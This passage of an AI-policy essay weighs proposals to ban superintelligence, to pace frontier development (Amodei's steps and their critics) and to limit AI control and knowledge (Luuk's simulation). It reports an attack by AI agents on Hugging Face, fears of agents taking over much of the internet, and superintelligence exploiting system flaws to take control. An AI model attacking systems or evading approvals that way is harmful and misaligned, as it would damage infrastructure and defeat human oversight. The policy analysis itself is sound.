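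He also doubts that greater cognitive ability would bring runaway growth, partly because many engines and power plants already achieve 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics allows. This argument is less reassuring about the harm a machine could do with existing power plants and computers.

On the highest estimate of the risk, the research programme in the first table saves about 1.2 million lives in expectation for $10 billion, or $8,500 per life. The best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a donor could accept every figure in the worked example and still give to a health charity. If the programme cut the risk by a twentieth instead of a hundredth, it would save a life for about $1,700 and would be the better choice. Nobody knows which of these two reductions is closer to the truth, whereas charities can test at least some of their claims.

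Society can support several causes at once, but each extra dollar or hour spent on AI could be spent on something else. The argument from ignorance therefore cannot show that AI deserves unlimited attention.

### The call for a ban

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. The second condition is close to the consent that Haggstrom wants.

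The statement doesn't rely on any particular estimate of the ceiling. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on it forbids nothing anyone could build, but regulators wouldn't know that or which project might produce one, so they would probably have to restrict the training of powerful AI systems in general. People would lose some useful AI even if the ceiling were low. A ban is easier to justify when AI is more likely to be capable of reaching a dangerous level, and when weaker systems could provide more of the benefits.

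The first condition may be hard to meet. If scientists can learn to control a superintelligence only by studying machines nearly as intelligent, a ban that also covered those machines could prevent the consensus needed to lift it. A ban that allowed carefully controlled research would reduce this problem but would be harder to enforce.

### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing AI development without halting training. His main reasons were how fast AI was improving its successors and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

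This case depends very little on how high the ceiling is. It would fail if AI progress were about to stop, but it does not require machines far above the human level. The agents Amodei describes would only need to be better than today's agents.

Anthropic committed to the first of his three steps, giving independent evaluators access similar to what its employees have. The second is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third is for their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that Anthropic's commitment lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't slow it down, and that every real limit on speed depends on others. That is accurate, though evaluators would make it easier to check whether a company was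 keeping a later promise to slow down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind. This possible conflict of interest is a reason for governments to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

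According to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should be slower. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The governments' refusal makes the second and third steps much less likely to reduce the risk, even if the reasons for them are sound.

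In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November, Amodei suggested that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from an uncertain model that assumes the rule would apply to every improvement, however small.

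A two-month delay can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. About 10 million people die worldwide in two months. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by about 0.13 percentage points. Whether it would lower the risk that much depends on what safety researchers could do in two months.

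Lifland thinks they would need many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have it resume only if China is determined to race, and then as slowly as it safely can. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also finds Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company encourages others to race by racing itself. Amodei and Lifland both expect AI to become extremely capable, so the disagreement is mostly about how hard superintelligence would be to control and how much time countries can gain.

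### Limiting control instead of intelligence

Luuk (November 2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a machine's power depends on what it knows and can do, as well as on how well it thinks. He would keep dangerous knowledge away from AI systems and require independent approval, sometimes with physical keys, for their most consequential actions. These measures do not limit intelligence, and he recommends them for AI at any level of capability, so they do not depend on an estimate of the ceiling.

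Luuk supports it with a simulation in which agents choose hypotheses to test. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it deliberately picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a and b are the intelligence of the weaker and stronger agents, and r is the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress, the stronger agent finds a useful one faster by a factor of:

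[b + (1 − b)r] ÷ [a + (1 − a)r]

When a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the stronger agent is 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer but never exceeds nine (0.9/0.1). When Luuk added compulsory approvals to a digital task, the advantage fell from 8.6 to 2.8. In a physical setting, where each experiment took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

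The limit of nine comes from the numbers Luuk chose. If the weaker agent picked the best hypothesis only once in a thousand tries, the limit would be 900. How much faster a machine could be than people therefore depends on how far people are from the ceiling, which is the original question. The simulated agents also cannot invent a quicker experiment, whereas a very intelligent scientist might. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not an empirical model of real AI systems.

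Luuk objects to the suggestion that governments should limit intelligence instead of control and knowledge. He argues that if AI improves very fast, nobody can reduce the intelligence of a running system in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge also have time to work. But governments could restrict training before a dangerous system exists. His better objections are that a weaker system is less useful and that another developer may build the stronger one anyway.

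Luuk's proposal is weakest in purely digital settings, where an AI can act faster than people can respond. The attack on Hugging Face took place in such a setting. Luuk accepts that if every complex system has a flaw through which a superintelligence could take control, restrictions on access would eventually fail, and safety would depend on giving the machine the right goals. He denies that every system must have such a flaw, or that a machine could always use it before people reacted. Independent approvals are worth having however high the ceiling on intelligence is, but people who think it may be very high have less reason to rely on them alone.
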